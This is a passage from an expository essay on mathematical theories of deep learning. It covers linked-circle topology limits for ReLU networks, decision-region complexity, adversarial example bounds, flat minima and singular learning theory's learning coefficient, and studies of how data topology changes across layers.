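This argument fails when the layers are as wide as the input, because W then need not send any direction to zero. Olah's proof covers such layers for tanh, which has a continuous inverse, but not for ReLU, which maps all negative numbers to zero. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) gives a proof that covers both. Its main example is a pair of interlocked circles of radius 1, X and Y, in three-dimensional space. X lies flat, Y stands upright, and each passes through the centre of the other. The network has to tell the points of X from the points of Y.

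The *linking number* measures how the circles interlock. To find it, give each curve a direction, draw both on a flat sheet and look at the places where one curve crosses the other. A crossing counts as +1 if the upper strand would have to turn anticlockwise to point the same way as the lower one, and as −1 if it would have to turn clockwise. The linking number is half the sum. The interlocked circles have two crossings of the same sign, so their linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the chosen directions. If one circle merely lies on top of the other, the two crossings have opposite signs and the linking number is 0. An integral due to Gauss gives the same number:

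link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³.

Each pair of points, x on one curve and y on the other, determines a direction from y to x. The integral is the net number of times these directions cover the sphere of all possible directions.

The proof relies on the linking number staying constant while the curves move without touching each other. It must stay constant because it varies continuously and is always a whole number. If a plane separates the two curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side of the plane. There is then only one direction from the first curve to the second, and a single direction doesn't cover the sphere, so the linking number is 0. The final flat cut can therefore work only if the earlier layers have changed the linking number from ±1 to 0.

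An invertible affine map cannot do this. It may rotate, stretch or mirror the space, but it never sends two different points to the same point. The linking number stays the same, except that mirroring reverses its sign.

A monotonic activation function cannot do it either. Let every point z of both curves slide in a straight line to its new position σ(z), so that at time t it is at (1 − t)z + tσ(z). Take a point x on one curve and a point y on the other. They differ in at least one coordinate, say xᵢ < yᵢ. If σ never decreases, then σ(xᵢ) ≤ σ(yᵢ), so x stays strictly below y in that coordinate until the very end. The curves can touch only at the last moment, when the activation function gives x and y the same representation. If they don't touch, the linking number hasn't changed. (For a function that never increases, the same argument works after a reflection, which can only reverse the sign.)

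That leaves affine maps that flatten some direction v. Suppose such a map keeps the images of the two curves apart. Sliding Y along v doesn't change its image, so we can move Y far away from X without the curves touching, because any point where they met would have its image in both curves' images. The linking number is therefore still ±1. But a plane now separates the curves, so the linking number must be 0. This contradiction shows that the flattening map must make the two images intersect.

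Once two points have the same representation, they also share one in every later layer. So no network of this kind can separate the circles perfectly, whatever its weights or number of layers. This is an explanation by constraint. The proof also holds for closed surfaces of dimensions m and n in a space of m + n + 1 dimensions. A point inside a circle in the plane is the case m = 0, n = 1, so the proof covers Olah's disc and ring for ReLU as well as tanh.

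Yang (2025) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, also by counting how often directions cover a sphere. His argument for ReLU has a small error, since the gradual deformation he uses doesn't satisfy his own definition. The result still holds because the deformation keeps the classes apart until the final moment.

### Ways around the obstacle

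Folding space removes the obstacle. In Ren and Lim's construction, the circles are X = (cos t, sin t, 0) and Y = (0, 1 + cos s, sin s). The construction replaces the second coordinate with 1 minus its absolute value, then takes the absolute value of all three coordinates. X becomes the arc (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and Y becomes the arc (0, |cos s|, |sin s|). The sum of the second and third coordinates minus the first is at most 0 on the first arc and at least 1 on the second, so a plane separates them.

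Several common components of neural networks can produce such a fold:

- **A nonmonotonic activation function.** GELU, which many language models use, dips slightly below zero before it rises. An affine map can shift the data to the dip, where the function folds them.
- **A skip connection**, which adds a layer's input to its output. Since |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x), a ReLU layer with a skip connection can compute the absolute value exactly. Networks built from such blocks are called ResNets.
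- **Attention**, the operation by which language models mix information from different tokens. Its output is a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. Ren and Lim feed it two copies of a coordinate x and choose weights for which the output works out to x + 1 − s(25x + 3.5), where s is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This function falls between about −0.27 and −0.01 and then rises, which is enough for a fold.

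Adding one dimension also lets a network separate the linked circles. In four dimensions, one circle can move past the other through the fourth coordinate, much as a person steps over a line on the floor. Ren and Lim's proof instead uses a 2017 theorem by Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke. It guarantees that ReLU networks with d + 1 units per layer, given enough layers, can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded part of d-dimensional space, including the function that is 0 on one class and 1 on the other. The linked circles are one proof that width d is not enough to approximate every such function.

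### Trained networks on linked shapes

Ren and Lim trained networks with three units per layer on 6,000 points from two slightly thickened linked circles, with a fifth of the points held back for testing. They trained each set-up from 30 random initialisations. No plain ReLU network classified more than 92.8 per cent of the test points correctly. The best GELU networks reached 100 per cent with 5, 8 and 12 layers, and the best ReLU networks with skip connections reached it at every depth from 3 to 8 layers.

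The theorem explains why the plain ReLU networks couldn't separate the complete circles. It doesn't predict the 92.8 per cent accuracy, since a network can confine its errors to a small patch where the circles collide. It also doesn't explain why the average accuracy of the ReLU networks fell from 84.3 per cent with 3 layers to 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing, with 20. A deeper network could match a shallower one by passing some of its numbers on unchanged, so this decline must come from training. GELU networks fell to 52.8 per cent at the same depth. Even at moderate depths they averaged only about 90 per cent, so most of them did little to unlink the circles, although they can.

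Measurements inside the best networks agree with the proof. In the ReLU network, the smallest distance between the two classes fell from 0.83 to 0.06 after one layer and to zero after two. The GELU network unlinked the circles in its first layer, which left them 0.11 apart, and later layers increased the distance to 1.41. In a separate experiment with a disc and a ring, Ren and Lim found that the first block of a width-two ResNet had learned approximately the fold |x|. This fold explains how the ResNet succeeds at a task where, for topological reasons, a plain network must fail.

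The results are less clear-cut in higher dimensions. Ren and Lim placed several pairs of linked spheres in five-dimensional space and trained networks with five layers of five units each. The table gives the best percentage accuracy in 100 runs. Swish is another nonmonotonic activation function.

| Network | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.6 | 87.9 | 80.2 |
| ReLU with skip connections | 100.0 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
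| GELU | 98.8 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Swish | 97.0 | 91.6 | 84.3 |

With a single pair, the plain ReLU network does almost as well as the others. According to Ren and Lim, this is because the patch where it has to make errors takes up a smaller share of the space as the dimension rises. With many pairs, the nonmonotonic functions do about four points better, but skip connections, which can also produce folds, bring no clear gain. The theorem applies only to the first row, so the errors in the other rows must have a different cause, such as too few layers or unsuccessful training.

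With extra width, too, training can fall short of what is possible. For ten pairs of linked spheres in seven dimensions, a width of eight removes the topological obstacle, but five-layer ReLU networks averaged 86.7 per cent at that width, slightly worse than the 87.9 per cent at width seven. The average rose to 95.4 per cent at width 14 and 99.6 per cent at width 35.

### Are classes of photographs linked?

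Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reduced each photograph from 3,072 numbers to three, using the three directions in which the photographs vary most, and searched for loops of one class that interlock with loops of another. They repeated the search 11 times with newly altered copies of the photographs. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in at least 70 per cent of the runs.

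Networks also tended to confuse classes that were linked more often. The rank correlation between linking and confusion was about 0.48, compared with 0.41 for the average distance between the classes' pixels. Ren and Lim stress that this evidence is correlational and that the links exist in the three-dimensional projection, not necessarily in the original space.

That caveat is serious because two shapes can have a linking number only if their dimensions add up to one less than the dimension of the space. Two loops, for example, can have one only in three dimensions. In the space of all 3,072 numbers, the dimensions of the two shapes would have to add up to 3,071. If each class of photographs lies on a surface of a few dozen dimensions, as the manifold hypothesis suggests, the classes have room to move past each other and the theorem poses no obstacle. Olah had already noted that 2n + 2 dimensions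 are enough to untangle any n-dimensional manifolds.

The links also depend on the projection. In a control test, projecting in random directions linked 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for the original three directions. And the correlation with confusion doesn't match the theory's prediction. Linking should be a problem for monotonic networks without skip connections but not for GELU networks, yet in the deepest networks without skip connections the correlation was 0.44 for ReLU and 0.50 for GELU. A likelier explanation is that similar-looking animals overlap in the projection and are also hard for any kind of network to tell apart.

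A comparison of activation functions supports the theory somewhat better. Without skip connections, all three nonmonotonic functions beat all four monotonic ones at telling deer from dogs, a strongly linked pair. The best nonmonotonic function beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points for frogs and ships, a weakly linked pair, but accuracies near 98 per cent left little room for a larger one. Skip connections removed the advantage, as the theorem would suggest. When Ren and Lim compared ReLU and GELU on birds and deer, the gap was largest, at 6.5 points, for the photographs closest to a detected link. But there were only 31 of these, so the gap amounts to about two photographs.

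### Counting pieces and holes

Other theorems concern how complicated a network's decision regions can become. Depth matters because each layer can multiply the folds made by earlier layers. For example, two ReLU units can compute 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying the same function to the result folds the interval again. Twenty such layers, with 40 units in all, divide the interval into more than a million linear regions, while a single layer of 40 units can divide it into at most 41.

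Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use folds to build decision regions with many pieces and holes. For inputs of dimension d and layers of n₁, …, n_L units, they define

M = 2⌊n₁/2d⌋ × … × 2⌊n_{L−1}/2d⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the last layer has at least 4d units, some choice of weights gives a decision region whose number of pieces β0 grows at least in proportion to M^d · n_L. For the holes of each dimension k between 1 and d − 1, βₖ grows at least in proportion to M^k · n_L.

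A network with two inputs and six layers of eight units can use its first five layers to fold a square into 1,024 × 1,024 small squares. The last layer then produces the same pattern in each small square, up to mirroring. If all 48 units were in one layer, their 48 lines would divide the plane into at most 1,177 parts, so a decision region could have at most 1,177 pieces. Ergen and Grillo prove that the Betti numbers can grow only polynomially with the number of units when the number of layers is fixed, but can grow exponentially with depth. Their construction still works when the weights change slightly.

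Gharesifard (2026), in *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets*, gives upper limits for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The limits depend on the architecture but not on the weights, so they hold however the network is trained. They are extremely loose. For a network with a single input and one layer of ten tanh units, his formula allows a constant times 2²³¹ changes of label. He explains that the limit has to cover every possible choice of weights and doesn't describe a typical trained network.

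Typical networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed this in two papers from 2019, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They proved that when a network with random weights divides a line into linear regions, the average number of regions grows only in proportion to the total number of units. A network with 40 units has on the order of 40 regions on average, even if specially chosen weights could produce a million. For inputs of dimension d, the average grows no faster than the number of units to the power d, however the units are divided into layers. The proofs concern networks before training, but in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments the number stayed far below the maximum after training too.

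*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) reports a similar result for topology. In samples of 50 untrained networks per architecture, the average Betti numbers of the boundary between the classes stayed almost constant as shallow networks became wider, but varied more in deep networks.

Ergen and Grillo present their result as a rigorous explanation of why deeper networks are better equipped for topologically rich data. The explanation works if the data have an enormous number of pieces or holes and the network has to be small. Nobody has shown that photographs or texts are like this, and the folded networks used in the proof are very unlike the ones that Hanin and Rolnick observed. Capacity also can't explain generalisation, because a network that can form a decision region with a million pieces can put them in the wrong places, and the theorems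 don't determine which of the possible regions training will find.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

An *adversarial example* is an input changed very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Olah suspected that topology might play a part, because a network that cannot untangle two classes may stretch the tangled parts as thin as possible, making its output change abruptly between neighbouring points. In 2018, two groups proposed a different geometric explanation, which would apply to every classifier.

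Their arguments rely on the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√n in size. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single round cap. But a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface starts only about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, from the equator, and nearly all the points are near the equator. The average distance from a point to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million, it is still at most about 0.21, less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

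This theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. Ali Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, weakened the first assumption. They considered images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and allowed any distribution with a bounded density. Let U be the highest density of a class, where U = 1 means that its members are spread evenly over the cube. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or lies within a distance ε of a point that the classifier labels differently, with a probability of at least

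1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This holds for every class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and so for all classes except possibly one. For U = 1 and ε = 2, the probability exceeds 99.9999 per cent. A change of size 2 is small, because two random points of this 3,072-dimensional cube are about 23 apart.

But real images are far from evenly spread. If the images in a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, they would occupy a fraction 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula then gives a positive probability only for ε above about 26, more than the distance between two random points. If the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite and the theorem has no consequences for them. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that the limit depends on the data, not only on the number of dimensions.

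Later work has made it less likely that this argument explains the adversarial examples found in practice. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the limit for real image collections and concluded that it accounts for only part of the vulnerability of the best classifiers of the time. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the space, and that one does exist if the classes are concentrated strongly enough and lie far enough apart. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that natural images allow much more robust classification than evenly spread data would.

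## Theorems about which solutions training prefers

A network's architecture usually allows many parameter settings that fit the training examples, and some of these do badly on other data. A large network could, for example, label every training scan correctly and guess on all the others. Training still tends to reach settings that generalise, and two theories try to explain why from the shape of the loss landscape around the solution. According to the older one, good solutions lie in wide, flat valleys. Singular learning theory is instead based on how many ways the parameters can change without raising the loss.

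### Flat minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a solution generalises well if it lies in a large region of parameter space where the error hardly changes. Such a solution takes few bits to describe because its parameters need little precision, and a short description has little room for chance details of the training data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives a more visual reason. The boundary between the classes lies farther from the training points at a flat minimum than at a sharp one, where it passes so close to some points that a small change to the parameters pushes it across them.

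One common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which give the curvature along each weight's axis. In the earlier example of a network with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the trace at any point in the valley w₁w₂ = 1 is 2(w₁² + w₂²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). The second solution is about 50 times as sharp, yet both networks multiply their input by 1 and so make the same predictions.

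Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that ReLU networks have the same problem. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying the weights into a layer by α and dividing the weights out of it by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. They used this symmetry against three definitions of flatness:

- **Curvature.** Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of any nonzero Hessian at a minimum as large as one likes, and its trace with it.
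- **The worst loss nearby.** In the two-parameter example, a step of length 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss to at most about 0.02. The same step from (10, 0.1) can raise it to about 1.
- **The volume of the surrounding low-loss region.** This is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless all the weights in one of its layers are zero. In the example, the region where the loss is below ε is a strip of width 2√ε/w₁ at each positive w₁, and the strip narrows too slowly for its total area to be finite.

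Woodward's conditions on interventions are usually hard to meet when the intervention is on a shape, but rescaling a network's weights meets them easily. Rescaling changes the sharpness without changing any output, so the error on new data stays the same. Sharpness in this sense therefore cannot be what makes a network generalise, though it could still be a symptom. Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the solutions standard training finds, those that generalise well had tended to be flatter.

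One fix is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling does not change. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when each parameter changes in proportion to its size. A 1 per cent change in w₁ has the same effect on w₁w₂ at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so the two solutions are equally sharp by this measure. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already proposed another measure unaffected by rescaling.

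These measures resolve the objection in principle, but later tests have been discouraging. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) applied variants of adaptive sharpness to transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models and many image classifiers. The correlation with test error was near zero or negative, meaning that sharper networks sometimes did better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that on synthetic tasks a network can generalise perfectly at either a flat or a sharp minimum.

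### The learning coefficient

A statistical model is *regular* if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small movement of the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. All other models are *singular*. Rescaling alone makes ReLU networks singular. Another reason is that a unit's incoming weights have no effect when its outgoing weights are all zero.

Standard statistical theory approximates the loss around a solution by a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. In a singular model some directions are flat, and others rise more slowly than a parabola. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from the early 2000s, describes such a minimum by how fast the surrounding low-loss region shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

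V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is its *multiplicity*. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance ε requires λ extra bits of precision in the parameters. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1. Flat directions lower λ, so a solution with a lower λ is effectively simpler.

| Loss near the minimum | V(ε) for small ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
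| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | about 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |

The first loss is a round bowl with a single lowest point. The third is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin, and this crossing is the singularity. (The volumes for the last two rows are those inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.)

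Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that the rescaling objection does not apply to λ. A smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive bounds, so it affects the constant c but not λ or m. For example, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have λ = 1/2. However, λ does not measure how strongly a valley curves, which affects only c.

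### Why Bayesian inference favours degenerate solutions

Bayesian inference does not pick a single parameter setting. It starts from a prior φ, which gives every setting a weight before any data arrive, and multiplies each weight by the probability that the setting assigns to the n training examples. The new weights, scaled to add up to 1, form the posterior. A region W of parameter space gets a share of the posterior proportional to

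Z = ∫_W e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Lₙ is the average training loss, measured as a negative log-probability. The *free energy* of the region is F = −log Z, so regions with low free energy get most of the weight. Watanabe proved that around a minimum w*,

F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. Suppose one solution has the regular shape w₁² + w₂², another has the degenerate shape w₁²w₂², and there are n = 10,000 examples, so log n is 9.21 and log log n is 2.22. Without the fit term, the regular solution has a free energy of 9.21 and the degenerate one has ½ × 9.21 − 2.22 = 2.39. If both fit equally well, this difference of about 6.8 gives the degenerate solution some 900 times as much posterior weight. The regular solution gets more weight only if its loss is lower by more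 than about 0.0007 per example.

Accuracy matters more as the amount of data grows. If the degenerate solution's loss is 0.0001 higher per example, 10,000 examples add only 1 to its free energy, which is still the lower of the two. With 100,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10, while the advantage from degeneracy has grown only to 8.2, so most of the weight moves to the regular solution. The formula thus allows learning to switch suddenly from a simpler, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one.

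Watanabe also proved a theorem that connects λ to error on new data, which is distinct from free energy. If some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, the expected error of the Bayesian prediction exceeds the unavoidable minimum by approximately λ/n. A network with a million parameters can therefore generalise as if it had far fewer.

### What the formula leaves out

Calculating the integrals directly for the two simple shapes, with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, gives the degenerate solution about 630 times the weight of the regular one, rather than 900. The remainder term, which includes the effects of the prior and the constant c, accounts for the difference. It stays bounded as n grows, but it can be large when a network has many parameters. ResNet18, a standard image network, has about 11 million parameters, and researchers often train it on the 50,000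 photographs of CIFAR-10. Nobody has shown that the terms in λ and m outweigh the remainder in such a case.

The theorem also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. ReLU's corner can violate this. Another condition is that all the best parameter settings in the region make the same predictions. This condition is part of a technical assumption, and Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable that assumption is for real data. Even when the conditions hold, λ is very hard to calculate. Mathematicians have exact values for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, and for a few other models. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still gives only upper limits.

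Joar Skalse raised a more basic objection in 2023. A low λ means that a solution is simple *for a particular model*, which need not make it simple in any other sense. Lau and colleagues accept the point and illustrate it with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ is a random table of values. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ = 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ = 1/16, so it is biased toward the random table. Saying that networks learn simple functions because training favors a low λ is therefore circular, unless someone also shows that a low λ in neural networks goes with functions that are simple in an independent sense. Lau and colleagues have no proof of this, but they think it is plausible because a network's parameters work more like a program's source code than like a dial between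 two ready-made functions.

### Measuring λ while a network learns

Since nobody can calculate λ for a large network, Lau and colleagues estimate it. A procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics wanders through parameter space from the trained setting w*. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, adds random noise and includes a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*).

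If many directions are free, the loss stays low throughout the walk and the estimate is small. For deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates closely matched the known values. In ResNet18, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of each step into the next) all lowered the estimate and raised the accuracy on new images. This fits the theory, but each of these settings affects many aspects of training, so λ may not explain the improvement.

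In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate throughout training. Their main example was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model did.

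| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that complete the induction circuit |

An *induction circuit* continues repeated text. If "Prior Art" has occurred once, the circuit raises the probability of "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in a fifth stage. Training runs from other random starting points had similar stages. A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best answer without them. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000.

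In this second model, ordinary Hessian-based measures did not reveal the stage boundaries, which suggests that λ̂ captures something that curvature measures miss. But λ̂ also fell during some stages, including the language model's third, whereas in the standard examples of Bayesian jumps λ rises as the loss falls. A drop in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account an open problem. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, and a network partway through training is not at one. The experiment shows that changes in degeneracy and changes in structure occur at the same time. Despite the word "drives" in its title, the paper leaves it to future work to establish that the changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure.

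### Individual heads and larger models

An estimate for the whole network shows that something has changed but not what. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) therefore defined versions of λ for parts of a network and for particular kinds of data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) then studied how such a quantity responds to slight changes in the data, such as adding a little more computer code to the training mixture. They call the rate of response a *susceptibility*.

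Estimating it requires no retraining. The random walk changes the weights of one attention head, and the researchers record how the overall loss and the loss on one token rise and fall together. If changes that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, the head probably helps predict that token. Baker and colleagues did this for the 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, and searched the resulting table for its main patterns of variation.

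The strongest pattern was common to all heads and separated the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The next pattern had one sign on the five heads of the induction circuit and the opposite sign on all the others, and it reappeared in all four networks trained from different starting points. This is a good result for a method that was given no information about the circuit, although the pattern accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variance in either layer and the circuit was already known from other work.

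*Patterning* (2026) reversed the procedure. Giving more or less weight to the training examples associated with the second pattern made the induction circuit form earlier or later. Because this intervention was on the data, it doesn't show that the circuit changed through the geometry of the loss landscape. Groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities also appear in larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) identified them in a model with 14 million parameters and found that the tokens stayed grouped in models with up to 1.4 billion.

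In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report the most demanding test so far. They studied how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, predicts closing brackets in strings such as "( [ ] )". They first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components by removing and restoring components. They then measured the loss landscape around every component at 154 points in training.

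At the end of training, removing components with higher estimates of λ tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its importance (median correlation 0.51). Most of this was a trend common to the whole model, since replacing each component's importance with the median over all components gave almost the same figure, 0.50.

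Two findings cast doubt on earlier estimates for large models. With the usual settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it had left the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When Ji and colleagues kept the changes small enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the correction for slower or faster rises in the loss was about 0.03 per cent. The estimate also kept increasing as they tightened the tolerance on the loss, because there was no gap between constrained and free directions, so the model had no single λ at the scales they could measure. These results come from one model and one artificial task, but they suggest that published values are more useful for comparing networks than as measurements of the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

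### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian inference, which weighs all parameter settings at once, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point. This is the largest gap in the argument, and even a perfect measurement would not close it. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relation between the two methods as an open problem, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the link between the theory and the stages of ordinary training conjectural.

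*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the usual argument for a connection, which starts from the randomness of the batches. Each update is a step down the true gradient plus noise. If the steps are small, the batches are small compared with the data set, and the noise varies slowly across parameter space, then the path eventually visits parameter settings in roughly the proportions given by a *tempered* posterior. Tempering changes the weight given to fit relative to the volume of a region.

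*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) disputes this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, gradient descent ends up on a line in a space of many dimensions. The posterior spreads over the whole space and gives that line zero probability, so the two distributions are infinitely far apart by the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This rules out treating the two procedures as interchangeable in general, though a single solvable model doesn't settle what large networks do.

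Defenders of the theory have responded by weakening the claim. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. They conclude that, for reasonable training settings, the long-run distribution of gradient descent near a solution is a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions are accessible, and they report experiments that support this. The adjustment matters because training may be unable to reach a highly degenerate solution.

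*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies the motion itself rather than the posterior. It examines where added random noise carries gradient descent after the loss reaches zero. For the loss w₁²w₂², every point on the two axes has zero loss and λ = 1/2, but m is 1 along the axes and 2 at the origin. Suppose the process is on one axis, at distance x from the origin. The noise keeps pushing it slightly off the axis, and the gradient steps that bring it back also move it slightly towards the origin. On average this produces a pull of strength 1/x, which grows without limit as the process approaches the origin. Once there, it stays. Larsson's general theorem suggests that such a process moves through increasingly singular parts of the zero-loss set, as far as it can without leaving the set.

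Earlier work by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, which Larsson discusses, covers smooth valleys without crossings, where the noise moves the parameters towards flatter places. In the valley w₁w₂ = 1, noise of equal strength in all directions would tend to carry a network from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). Training can therefore favour flatness without affecting generalisation, since the network computes the same function at every point in this valley.

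Larsson's result is the most direct support for the claim that noisy training favors degenerate solutions, but he identifies the likely limit of the process without proving that the process converges to it. He also assumes that the loss is analytic and that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of the noise from real batches. His theorem concerns the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's λ describes the loss on the whole population from which the examples come. A setting can be highly degenerate for the first loss but not for the second, and Larsson does not establish how the two are related.

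## Experiments that follow the shape of data through the layers

Researchers measure the shape of a trained network's representations after each layer to find out what the network does to its data. Theorems about what networks can compute, or which solutions training favours, don't answer this question. The best-known study of this kind is *Topology of deep neural networks*, by Gregory Naitzat, Andrey Zhitnikov and Lek-Heng Lim. They concluded that networks operate by simplifying the data's topology, and proposed that this explains why ReLU works better than tanh and why networks need many layers.

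### Discs, linked rings and nested shells

Nobody knows the true topology of a large collection of photographs, so Naitzat and colleagues built three artificial data sets with known Betti numbers. In each, the network has to tell class A from class B.

| Data set | Class A | β0, β1, β2 of A | Class B | β0, β1, β2 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs in the plane | 9, 0, 0 | A larger disc with nine holes, which the discs of A fill | 1, 9, 0 |
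| D-II | Nine solid rings | 9, 9, 0 | Nine solid rings, each linked with a ring of A | 9, 9, 0 |
| D-III | Nine hollow shells | 9, 0, 9 | A ball inside each shell of A and a larger shell around it | 18, 0, 9 |

They trained networks with four to ten layers, mostly 15 units wide. The activation function was ReLU, tanh or leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. For each design they collected at least 30 networks that classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01 per cent of new points. They then passed a sample of class A through each network and estimated its Betti numbers at every layer.

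The estimate depends on how one measures distance. A layer can stretch one part of the cloud and shrink another, so a fixed cut-off in ordinary distance would not be comparable across layers. Naitzat and colleagues instead linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the smallest number of links between them. They chose k and the cut-off so that the method gave the correct Betti numbers for the input, then kept both fixed for all layers. For the discs, k was 14, and the software joined any two points at most two links apart.

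The Betti numbers fell from layer to layer and nearly always ended at the values for a single piece with no holes. They fell fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU and slowest with tanh. The loops of the linked rings were the hardest features to remove, and with tanh they survived through many layers. Varying the width between 15 and 50 units made little difference, but a bottleneck of three units forced a sudden drop in the Betti numbers.

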